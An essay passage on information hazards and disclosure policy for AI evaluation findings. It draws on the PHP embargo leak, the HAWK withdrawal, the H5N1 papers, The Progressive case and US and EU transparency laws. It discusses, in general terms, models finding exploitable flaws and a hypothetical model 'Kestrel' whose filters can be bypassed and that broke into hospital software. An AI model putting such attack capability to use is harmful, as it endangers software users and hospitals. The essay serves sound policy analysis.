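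An embargo is more likely to leak as more people join it. If each party has an independent 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five parties and about 45% with 30. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky coordinated a repair to DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. The patches were designed to be hard to interpret, because attackers can often work out a flaw by studying its repair. A security company accidentally published the details thirteen days after the patches were released. Katie Moussouris, who helped Kaminsky gather the people he needed, recounts the case in *PHP2Shell* (2026).

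Coordinated disclosure depends on a fix. Full disclosure does too, though less obviously, because pressure on maintainers helps only if they can do something about the problem. Without a fix, a deadline only determines when attackers get the information.

### The withdrawal of HAWK

Publishing an attack in full can be safe when nobody depends on the system it breaks. One example is HAWK, a candidate for an American digital signature standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Digital signatures let a computer check that a website or message is authentic. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that halved HAWK's effective key size. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company told HAWK's designers in June 2026 and published the attack on 28 July, with full technical details and demonstration code.

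That amounts to publishing all four layers. A cryptographer independently confirmed the result within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the public post, according to the company newsletter Qtonic Quantum (2026). The designers had known about the attack for weeks, so they had much longer than 17 hours to evaluate it.

Nobody was using HAWK, so publishing the full attack gave attackers no one to target, and withdrawing HAWK worked as well as a patch. Publication also let an outsider check the attack the same day. The case is a good reason not to assume operational detail must always stay secret.

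If a cipher that banks already use has a flaw, the banks can't withdraw it overnight, and replacing it everywhere could take years. Anthropic raised this problem itself and suggested that researchers, governments and industry work out an answer together.

The HAWK announcement did create an idea hazard. Anyone who read it learned that, for about $100,000, a model could find an important weakness in a scheme that had survived two years of expert review. Some readers may try the same on ciphers in use, but defenders can now look for those weaknesses first.

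### The leak about PHP

The two PHP flaws made public in October 2026 were far more dangerous, because about 70% of websites whose programming language is known run on PHP. The flaws could let a stranger run code on a website's server. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that researchers had found related bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026 the security firm Calif used AI to build working exploits.

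Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a small team of maintainers knew of the issue before the public did. This is some evidence that disclosure deadlines help. If someone had promised to publish the bugs in 2024, the maintainers might have fixed them while they still looked harmless.

Calif reported the first flaw on 11 August 2026, and the firm Wiz and OpenAI later sent their own reports. The embargo lasted until 20 October, when a Hacker News user posted the flaws' reference numbers, a severity rating and the range of affected versions. Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, notes that the post got the rating and the release date wrong. PHP's maintainers confirmed that patches were coming and released them on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report.

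The leak disclosed roughly what a headline result would. It showed attackers where to look, but it also let the British and European cybersecurity authorities tell organisations to prepare, and the European authority advised them to isolate systems they couldn't patch immediately. More serious breaches followed within hours. Calif mistakenly posted a video of an exploit, and the software company Chainguard shipped the embargoed repair more than six hours before the planned release.

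It is hard to say how much harm the leak did. Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). If that report is right, somebody knew about the flaws before the forum post, so the leak can't have caused that attempt. In *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, Barnes (2026) disputes the reports of early attacks. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that mass activity began shortly after the maintainers released the patches and that many servers were running outdated versions.

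Website owners largely avoided the wave of hacks that Whittaker and others had feared. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. But the alarm may have persuaded people to install the patches quickly, and attackers had only about a day between the leak and the repair, so the mild outcome doesn't show that an early headline is harmless.

Opponents of publication worry more about another episode from the same weeks. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, told *The Register* that one of the researchers had mentioned that a PHP bug was coming, and that his own team used a frontier model to find the same flaws that night. "A hint is a disclosure in skilled hands", Moussouris concludes. Lorenc had an interest in claiming the secret was already out, because he was defending his decision to ship the fix early. But his account is plausible, and it suggests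 that a capable model can quickly turn an idea hazard into a data hazard.

The hint was dangerous because it identified a target. A skilled team that reads "There is a serious flaw in PHP" knows which code to search. "Kestrel completed seven of 20 simulated attacks" identifies a tool, but not which software to search. A headline would be similarly dangerous if it identified an unrepaired hospital records system that Kestrel could break into.

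A patch also does not always make software safe. Someone publicly disclosed a separate critical PHP flaw two days after the October patches, and a fix came only in November (Arghire, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, 2026). The November updates also corrected an incomplete October fix (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026). An office that published its attack records on the day of the first patch could therefore publish too early.

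### Where the software comparison fails

AI researchers borrowed the language of software disclosure early. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the delay an experiment in responsible disclosure. Two master's students at Brown University soon reproduced the model. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, objected that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI was delaying by several.

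Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides were relying on a comparison with software flaws that might not hold. Maintainers can often patch a software flaw within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users can get it automatically over the internet. Defences against other dangers lack some or all of these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use, and the only complete remedy was to replace the systems by hand. Scientists still have no vaccine for some viruses. A centrifuge design helps a country build a nuclear bomb without helping its neighbour build a better shelter.

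AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are hard to patch. Criminals have already used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, which worked because people recognise one another by voice. No software update can change that habit. Software that detects fake voices might help, but it could require monitoring calls and would sometimes flag real people. The paper tentatively concludes that publishing AI research would make people less safe in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

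This conclusion gives only limited support for keeping findings secret. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about publishing research, including code and trained models, and a score helps an attacker much less than code or a trained model does. They also deliberately left out the non-security benefits of openness, such as public control over science, and acknowledged that openness helps people hold laboratories accountable. Publication could therefore make attacks slightly more likely and still do more good than harm.

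Events since 2020 have made the old model of disclosure fit AI findings better in some ways and worse in others. Many of the most alarming findings now concern breaking into software, where the model fits well because patches exist. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin 2026) relays OpenAI's statement that frontier AI had found the PHP flaws before attackers did. If Amazon's report of an earlier attempt is wrong, the case is a success for defenders. The model still fits biological findings badly, because nobody can patch the human body within weeks.

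AI has also made independent discovery easier. In the 2020 paper, independent discovery depended on expertise and resources, but Lorenc's team apparently needed only one night and a hint. If attackers can soon find the same flaws with their own models, keeping the flaws secret protects users for less time, and publishing them adds less harm. Moussouris expects AI-assisted audits to produce many more disclosures involving several parties. Long embargoes would then be harder to keep and less useful, but a short one could still help a great deal if maintainers used it to write the patch.

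### What the hazards imply for each layer

The rules and the decision give an attacker very little help. Publishing a list of the abilities that officials test for would also add little, despite the concern raised by Al-Zawahiri's letter, because governments and companies have already discussed the main ones at length. The exception is a test for a danger that outsiders have not considered, which the office could describe in general terms, such as "other biological risks".

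An office can usually publish the headline at once when the model is already known to be powerful, since few attackers would be surprised. It has a good reason to wait if the headline identifies a target that hasn't been repaired, or would direct attackers to an obscure model that anyone can use. If it waits, the office should be able to say what has to happen before it publishes.

Publishing scores and the basic method creates a modest idea hazard, most of which comes from breaking the scores down by category. The number of attempts, the computing budget and the state of the safeguards would give a capable attacker few ideas they would not try anyway. A table showing that Kestrel succeeded every time against one type of product is more useful to attackers, so the office could combine the categories until the product's maker has fixed it. Biological tests need more care. A report can give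 the overall success rates of novices and experts without listing the steps at which the model made up for a novice's lack of skill.

When operational detail can be published depends on whether the weakness it exploits can be fixed. Suppose five of Kestrel's seven attacks used flaws in particular products and two used weaknesses that no patch can remove. The office could publish records of the five once most users had installed the patches. If half of the remaining vulnerable servers are patched each month, an eighth are still exposed after three months, so a few months' delay would be sensible. The office should keep records of the other two secret for as long as those attacks work, and it should treat a laboratory protocol for a dangerous virus the same way.

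### When delay removes the hazard

Delaying publication works best when somebody can patch the model. If a certain kind of request gets past Kestrel's filters and the company runs the model on its own servers, the company can fix the filters for every user at once. The office could then retest the model to check the fix and publish the headline and scores within weeks. An attacker would mostly learn about a weakness that no longer existed.

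If the company withdraws Kestrel and no copies have escaped, a headline about its abilities directs attackers to a model they can't get. But the hospital software Kestrel broke into is still vulnerable, so the attack records remain dangerous until the software's makers repair it. Another company could also build a model with the same ability, so delaying disclosure until Kestrel is withdrawn removes the danger of naming it, but not the danger of revealing that such a model is possible.

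When anyone can download the model, nobody can reliably patch or withdraw it, so delaying publication helps only if defenders use the time, for example to repair hospital software. The office should warn them privately at the start and publish the headline and scores when the repairs are done or have stalled. After that, withholding them would mostly hurt defenders who had not received the private warning, because attackers could keep testing the model themselves.

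The hardest case is a downloadable model with a surprising biological ability and no good defence against it. Publishing the headline would show attackers which model to use, they would always be able to get it, and the office could not wait for a patch before publishing. Lawmakers deciding whether to allow the next such release would still need to know about the ability. An office could reasonably withhold even the headline for a long time in this case, although someone else may discover the ability, and the public could not check whether the danger was as great as the office believed.

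## Who should decide what is too dangerous to publish

If a company publishes everything except operational detail, someone still has to decide which passages are operational detail. A report on Kestrel might have four passages blacked out. The first is an exploit for unpatched hospital software. The second names the type of product the model broke into every time. The third describes a cheap way of running the test that competitors would like to copy, and the fourth records that two evaluators thought the company's threshold was too high. Under the moderate standard, the company should remove the exploit, withhold the product type until there is a patch, and publish the rest. A reader of the redacted report can't tell which redactions meet that standard.

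### Six possible deciders

At least six kinds of decider could make these cuts or check them:

| Decider | Expertise | Conflict of interest | Speed | Appeal against its decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model best, but may know little about pathogens or weapons | Severe: sales, legal liability, competitors | Days | Usually none |
| Security agency | Knows most about attackers | Gets blamed for attacks more than for silence | Days, if it wants to be quick | Appeals panel, then a court |
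| Independent expert board | Good, if members understand both the model and the danger | Members often work in the field | Weeks or months | Usually none, but often it can only advise |
| Court | Little, so it relies on witnesses | Least | Months or years | A higher court |
| Legislature | Little about particular cases | Lobbying and elections | Years, for a new law | Courts and the next election |
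| Outside evaluator who reads the unredacted text | Good on models, mixed on other subjects | Often depends on the company for access | Weeks | None, unless a law creates one |

The developer has to make the first judgment about what is too dangerous to publish, because nobody else has the text yet. Its conflict of interest is an obvious problem, but a lack of expertise can be as bad. A software company might publish a detail about a virus that any virologist would have removed.

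A security agency can correct that kind of mistake because it may know, for instance, that a criminal group is already looking for a way into hospital records. The US government already relies on such an agency for a related judgement, since the National Security Agency decides which models count as covered under Executive Order 14409. But agencies that break into foreign networks sometimes want a software flaw to stay unfixed. The government has a formal process for deciding whether to report the flaws it finds or keep them for its own use, and publishing a finding could take that choice away.

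Legislators are well placed to decide whether a company's fear of competitors justifies withholding a test method from the public, because that depends on whose interests count for more, and a biologist has no special authority on that question. But they are poorly equipped to judge whether a particular paragraph would help an attacker. A sensible system would therefore have a legislature set the permitted grounds for secrecy, the developer propose cuts, and someone without a stake in the product check them. Existing laws handle the first two tasks much better than the independent check.

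### What the laws of 2026 require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It places the strictest requirements on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted text, these large developers must publish the framework they use to manage catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

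New York's RAISE Act now closely resembles it. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the act's entire text and moved its start date to 1 January 2027.

The European Union takes a different approach in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose to follow to meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, covers only the most advanced models.

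| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | In use by companies that have signed |
| What the public gets | The framework, and summaries of assessments and results | The same | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Permitted reasons for removal | Trade secrets, the company's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | The same | Keeping safety and security measures effective, and protecting sensitive commercial information |
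| Duty to explain removals | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | The same | None in the measure on publication |
| Who gets the unredacted text | Nobody automatically, but the company must keep it for five years | The same, unless the state office adds a duty | The EU's AI Office, unless national security law requires redactions |

In both states the developer decides what to remove, and neither law lets readers appeal. The laws do require redactions to be "necessary" to protect one of the listed interests. A document with needless redactions arguably fails to comply, and California's attorney general could then seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But the attorney general would first have to suspect a problem with a passage that nobody in the state government had read. A company employee who assesses catastrophic risks could alert the attorney general, since SB 53 protects such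 employees when they report a violation.

Unlike a policy of publishing everything except operational detail, all three sets of rules allow redactions for commercial reasons. Kestrel's company could lawfully black out its cheap testing method under the California, New York or EU rules, although the EU regulator would still see it.

The state laws let companies publish summaries, a weakness that gets less attention than redaction. A company has to explain an omission only if it redacts something. If Kestrel's company writes a short summary that never mentions the evaluators' objection, it has redacted nothing and doesn't have to explain the omission. Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which would cover a summary that left out something essential, but they excuse statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A company can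 comply fully while publishing little more than its main result.

Developers must report some findings to the state but not to the public. Under SB 53, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule. In New York, the state office must agree to any such change. Both states exempt these reports from their public records laws. So if Kestrel were never released outside its company, a few Californian officials might learn from a summary that it was dangerous, but a newspaper could not obtain that summary through a public records request.

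New York's original act would have gone further by requiring developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, and to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended text gives those offices no such right to the unredacted protocols, and the final act dropped the audit, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state office that administers the act can still add reporting and publication duties by regulation.

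An act signed on 6 July made Illinois the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement takes effect in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). But the developer redacts the auditor's report before the state receives it (DLA Piper, 2026), so state officials won't know what the company removed, though the auditor will. The permitted grounds for redaction include trade secrets.

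The EU code comes closest to having someone other than the developer do the checking. Signatories give the AI Office every relevant test result, with the scoring method, any human scores for comparison, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, and the office can ask for more samples. The office normally gets the report by the time the model goes on sale, though a company acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the rest up to 15 business days later. An official reading Kestrel's report could see all four passages and notice that two had nothing to do with safety.

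It is less clear what the official could do next. Under the code, companies are to publish a summary with suitable removals, but there is no procedure for the AI Office to restore a passage or for a citizen to request that it do so. The office may also have too few people to read closely. When the code came out in 2025, the experts who had led the chapter's drafting supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff.

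Congress could still replace the state laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a draft bill that two House members, one from each party, released in June 2026. The bill would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks and would bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at AI development. A single national rule would be simpler, but it would end the differences between states, and comparing states is currently the only way to find out whether an audit catches needless redactions.

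### An expert board reverses itself on bird flu

Expert boards are the natural alternative to the developer, and one has already faced almost the same problem. In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Both teams had funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and wanted to learn whether the virus could start a pandemic. In August they submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

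The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. The board is mostly outside scientists, with some experts in security and law, and it can only advise. In December 2011 NIH announced that the board had unanimously recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and details that would let someone repeat the work. Scientists and health officials with a good reason to see the full text would get it privately.

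The journals waited while officials tried and failed to set up the private channel. Somebody would have had to decide which people in which countries qualified, and American export controls and FOIA were also obstacles. In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a meeting of experts, mostly flu researchers and including Fouchier and Kawaoka. The group favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

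The board met again at the end of March, read revised versions of both papers, questioned the two researchers and received a classified briefing. Fouchier had by then made clear that his virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, though many people had assumed from the early news reports that it had. The board also heard that knowing the mutations could help health workers recognise a dangerous strain in the wild. It now voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government granted him an export licence.

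One of the six dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained to NIH in a letter that leaked. He thought the organisers had arranged the March meeting to favour publication and had given too little time to people without a stake in the research. NIH rejected the charge. But the government had both convened the board and paid for the experiments, so it had an interest in ending the dispute. That makes Osterholm's complaint hard to dismiss, even if the majority was right.

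By March the board had better information and had lost the option it originally preferred, because private sharing had turned out to be impossible. Its reversal therefore doesn't prove that it was wrong the first time. Nobody is known to have used the papers in an attack, but that is weak evidence that publication was safe, because the harm the board feared was a rare one.

The failure of the private channel is probably the most useful lesson for AI findings. Publishing the conclusions and sharing the rest with people who need it works only if someone has already settled who qualifies, which laws apply and how the text will reach other countries. An office that found a dangerous biological ability in Kestrel would have no time to work this out. The dispute over the flu papers lasted about ten months from submission to the second publication, long enough for a company to replace Kestrel with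 a stronger model.

### A court blocks an article on the hydrogen bomb

American judges are extremely reluctant to stop someone from publishing, but one did in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), where the court had to weigh a technical danger for itself.

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, pieced together the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. He wanted to show that secrecy kept citizens out of the debate on nuclear weapons. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article and asked the Department of Energy to check material for accuracy. The department replied that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to rewrite it. The magazine refused, and in March 1979 the government sued.

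Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is Restricted Data from the moment someone produces it, even if no official has decided to classify it. The government interprets this to include what a private citizen works out alone. The ordinary classification system doesn't normally apply to a company's test of its own model, but this law might if the model designed part of a nuclear weapon during the test.

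Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country build such a bomb sooner, though it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building one takes the resources of a state. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage freedom of the press, but that wrongly letting it print could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

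Warren's reasoning on that last point is close to the argument against publishing Kestrel's exploits, and it is persuasive there. His comparison of mistakes is more troubling. It implies that even a tiny chance of a large enough harm outweighs any loss of liberty, so a judge who reasons this way will side with the government whenever it describes a terrible enough outcome. The judge needs some estimate of how much the article adds to what an attacker could already find, and that was the part of the case that failed.

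In May a researcher for the defence found government reports with much of the same information on the open shelves of the library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The government removed the reports and said it had declassified them by mistake. Warren kept the injunction in place. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who followed the case, wrote a long letter to a senator with his own account of the bomb and sent copies to newspapers. *The Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

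The injunction had held for nearly six months, but it bound only the magazine and the people connected with it. It couldn't stop Hansen, and the lawsuit had encouraged him. By going to court, the government had also confirmed that an amateur's article was close enough to the truth to be worth suppressing. Quietly refusing to comment would have avoided this idea hazard.

No appeals court ever ruled on whether Warren was right, so the case is a weak legal precedent. But it suggests that courts are a poor place to make the first decision about an AI finding. If an outside evaluator decided to publish Kestrel's attack records and the government sued, other researchers might be able to reproduce the attacks with their own models before both sides found expert witnesses.

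Warren proposed a panel of mediators to try to settle which passages needed to be removed. The government accepted, but the magazine declined because it didn't want to negotiate over a right to publish. A company that owes the public a report under a disclosure law would have much less reason to object to such a panel.

### Private inspection by a judge

Courts more often hear disputes over records the government refuses to release than attempts to stop publication. Under the Freedom of Information Act, a requester can ask a federal judge to consider the matter afresh. The agency must justify its refusal, and the judge may read the disputed records privately and order their release.

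In 1973 the Supreme Court held that judges in FOIA cases couldn't review an official's decision to classify a document. The next year Congress amended the act, over President Ford's veto, so that judges could inspect classified records and check whether officials had classified them properly. But the legislators who negotiated the final text also said that courts should give "substantial weight" to an agency's sworn explanation. Following that advice, judges usually decide from the explanation alone, and accept it if it is reasonably specific and plausible and nothing suggests bad faith.

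Judges have respectable reasons for this deference. A judge who reads an unfamiliar test of a model's cyber abilities may not know which line would help an attacker. The requester's lawyer hasn't seen the test and so can't explain why a line is harmless, which means the judge hears only from the government's experts. Judges, like officials, also risk more blame for a harmful release than for needless secrecy.

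The law also limits what judges can consider. When they review classified records, they ask only whether disclosure would damage national security, as the classifying official does, and don't weigh that damage against the benefit. If disclosing Kestrel's score would gain hospitals $2 million and cause an expected $50,000 in damage, a judge who believed both figures would still have to leave a properly classified score secret. Better-informed judges would be bound by the same rule unless Congress changed it.

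Some other obstacles are easier to remove. In the 1980s *The Washington Post* sued for records of the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. The judge appointed a special master, an outside lawyer with experience of intelligence law, to examine a sample of the thousands of pages and set out the arguments on each side. An appeals court let the appointment stand, but judges have rarely copied it. A technically trained special master could review AI findings in the same way. In Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the American testing framework, the central document is only seven pages long, so a judge could read it without a special master's help.

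Delay is the bigger difficulty. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* (2026), Adam Marshall, who litigates FOIA requests for journalists, calls the act "broken". The backlog of requests reached a record in fiscal year 2025, and the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete even a simple one. If Kestrel's score loses half its value every three months, it would lose nearly three-quarters in 171 days, before any lawsuit had begun. FOIA also covers only federal agencies, so it gives nobody a right to a report that exists only on a company's computers.

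### Safeguards for each redaction

No single person or body is ideal in every respect for deciding what to withhold, so the rules for each redaction matter a lot. Four safeguards recur in work on government secrecy, and they would suit AI findings with some changes.

Of these options, written reasons require the least effort. California and New York already require companies to describe the character of a redaction and justify it, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". The exception is necessary because "exploit for the leading hospital records system, not yet patched" would itself tell a skilled attacker where to look, but it also lets a company be vague about every redaction. A standard form would help. For each redacted passage, the company could state its length, which of the four layers it belongs to, which permitted ground applies, and who outside the company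 has read it. The exploit's entry might read "operational detail, two pages, public safety, fix pending". The company would have trouble filling in the same form to justify redacting the evaluators' objection.

With an expiry date, secrecy ends unless someone extends it. For the exploit, the redaction could expire 90 days after the patch. A laboratory protocol for a dangerous virus should have no automatic release date, though someone should still have to confirm the need for secrecy every few years. The state laws have no such rule. They require a company to keep the unredacted text for five years but never require the company to publish it. After that the company may delete the text, and then nobody could establish whether the redaction had been justified.

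An appeals body could overrule unjustified redactions. The federal panel that hears appeals over classified documents has released much of what agencies refused to release, but so slowly that most AI findings would be obsolete by the time it ruled. A panel for AI would need a deadline of perhaps 30 days and members who understood the subject. It would also need someone with access to the full text to argue for release, because readers who appeal a redaction can only guess what was removed.

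The panel should probably decide by majority. Suppose five people each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging any given passage. If any one of them can release it, a dangerous passage gets out about 41% of the time. Bostrom and fellow philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse, and Hansen's letter is a fair example. If any one of them can veto release instead, a harmless passage stays secret about 41% of the time, which is one way overclassification happens. Under majority rule, either mistake happens less than 1% of the time. The real advantage would be smaller because people trained in the same field tend to make the same mistakes, so a good panel would include members from outside security and outside the AI industry.

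Nobody can recall a passage once it is published, so an order to release one should take effect only after a week or so, giving the developer or a security agency time to challenge it in court. A wrongly withheld passage can still be released later, so every decision to withhold should include a review date.

Penalties for needless secrecy are the hardest safeguard to get right. An official who decides whether to publish Kestrel's score, in the earlier example, faced an expected personal cost of $1,000 from publishing and $10 from withholding. Let a be the chance that an auditor examines the decision, d the chance that the auditor then judges it needless, and F the fine. The official now withholds only when

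$1,000 > $10 + a × d × F.

If auditors check 5% of decisions, always recognise a needless secret and impose a fine of $20,000, withholding the score costs the official $1,010 on average, so the official publishes it. For a virus protocol, where secrecy is justified, d is the chance that the auditor makes a mistake. If that is 10%, withholding the protocol costs only $110, and the official still keeps it secret. But with a fine of $1 million, withholding it would cost $5,010, and the official would do better to publish it. With a fine that large, the official would keep the protocol secret only if auditors were wrong less than 2% of the time.

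Companies need larger penalties than officials do, because they have more to gain. With a 5% chance of detection, California's maximum fine of $1 million amounts to an expected fine of $50,000. A company that expected to lose $10 million in sales if customers read about Kestrel's weaknesses would take that risk. Requiring it to publish the redacted passage, with a statement that the redaction was unjustified, might deter it more than a fine and would be less likely to frighten an honest company into printing something dangerous.

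### Proposals from late 2026

California may soon require an independent check. On 18 November, Newsom published recommendations that include mandatory third-party oversight, baseline safety standards and emergency powers to shut models down (Rubio-Licht, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, 2026). His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026). A separate law, SB 813, takes effect on 1 January and sets up a framework for independent evaluations, but the office of Senator McNerney, the law's sponsor, describes the framework as voluntary.

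Some researchers would rather see how the current laws work first. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing test scores or permitted methods into a statute, but it applies much less to a rule about who may read a redacted passage, because that rule would suit the next generation of models as well as this one.

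In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal legislation that would make risk assessments and outside testing mandatory, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. Evaluators inside a company could check redactions faster than anyone else outside its management, since they would see the evidence before anyone had edited it. Whether this helped the public would depend on the evaluators' right to speak. METR could list the important evidence that Anthropic had not let it discuss, but that freedom came from an agreement with the company. A statute could give every evaluator the right to say "this redaction is not justified on safety grounds" without revealing the redacted material.

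David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The criticism has some merit, because large companies can afford resident evaluators more easily than small ones. A legislature could address part of it by having a public body choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on the companies. New York's RAISE Act will make large developers pay the cost of administering it once it takes effect in January 2027.

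On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement on human control of AI. It would cover disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026). Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026), so British companies and testers may wait some time for binding rules on publication.

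"Disclosure" in such an agreement could mean telling the public or telling only other governments. Even disclosure only to governments would be worth having if the agreement settled in advance who may receive operational detail, through what channel and under whose export rules. American officials had no such arrangements in the winter of 2011, when they needed to get two papers on bird flu to the right people abroad.
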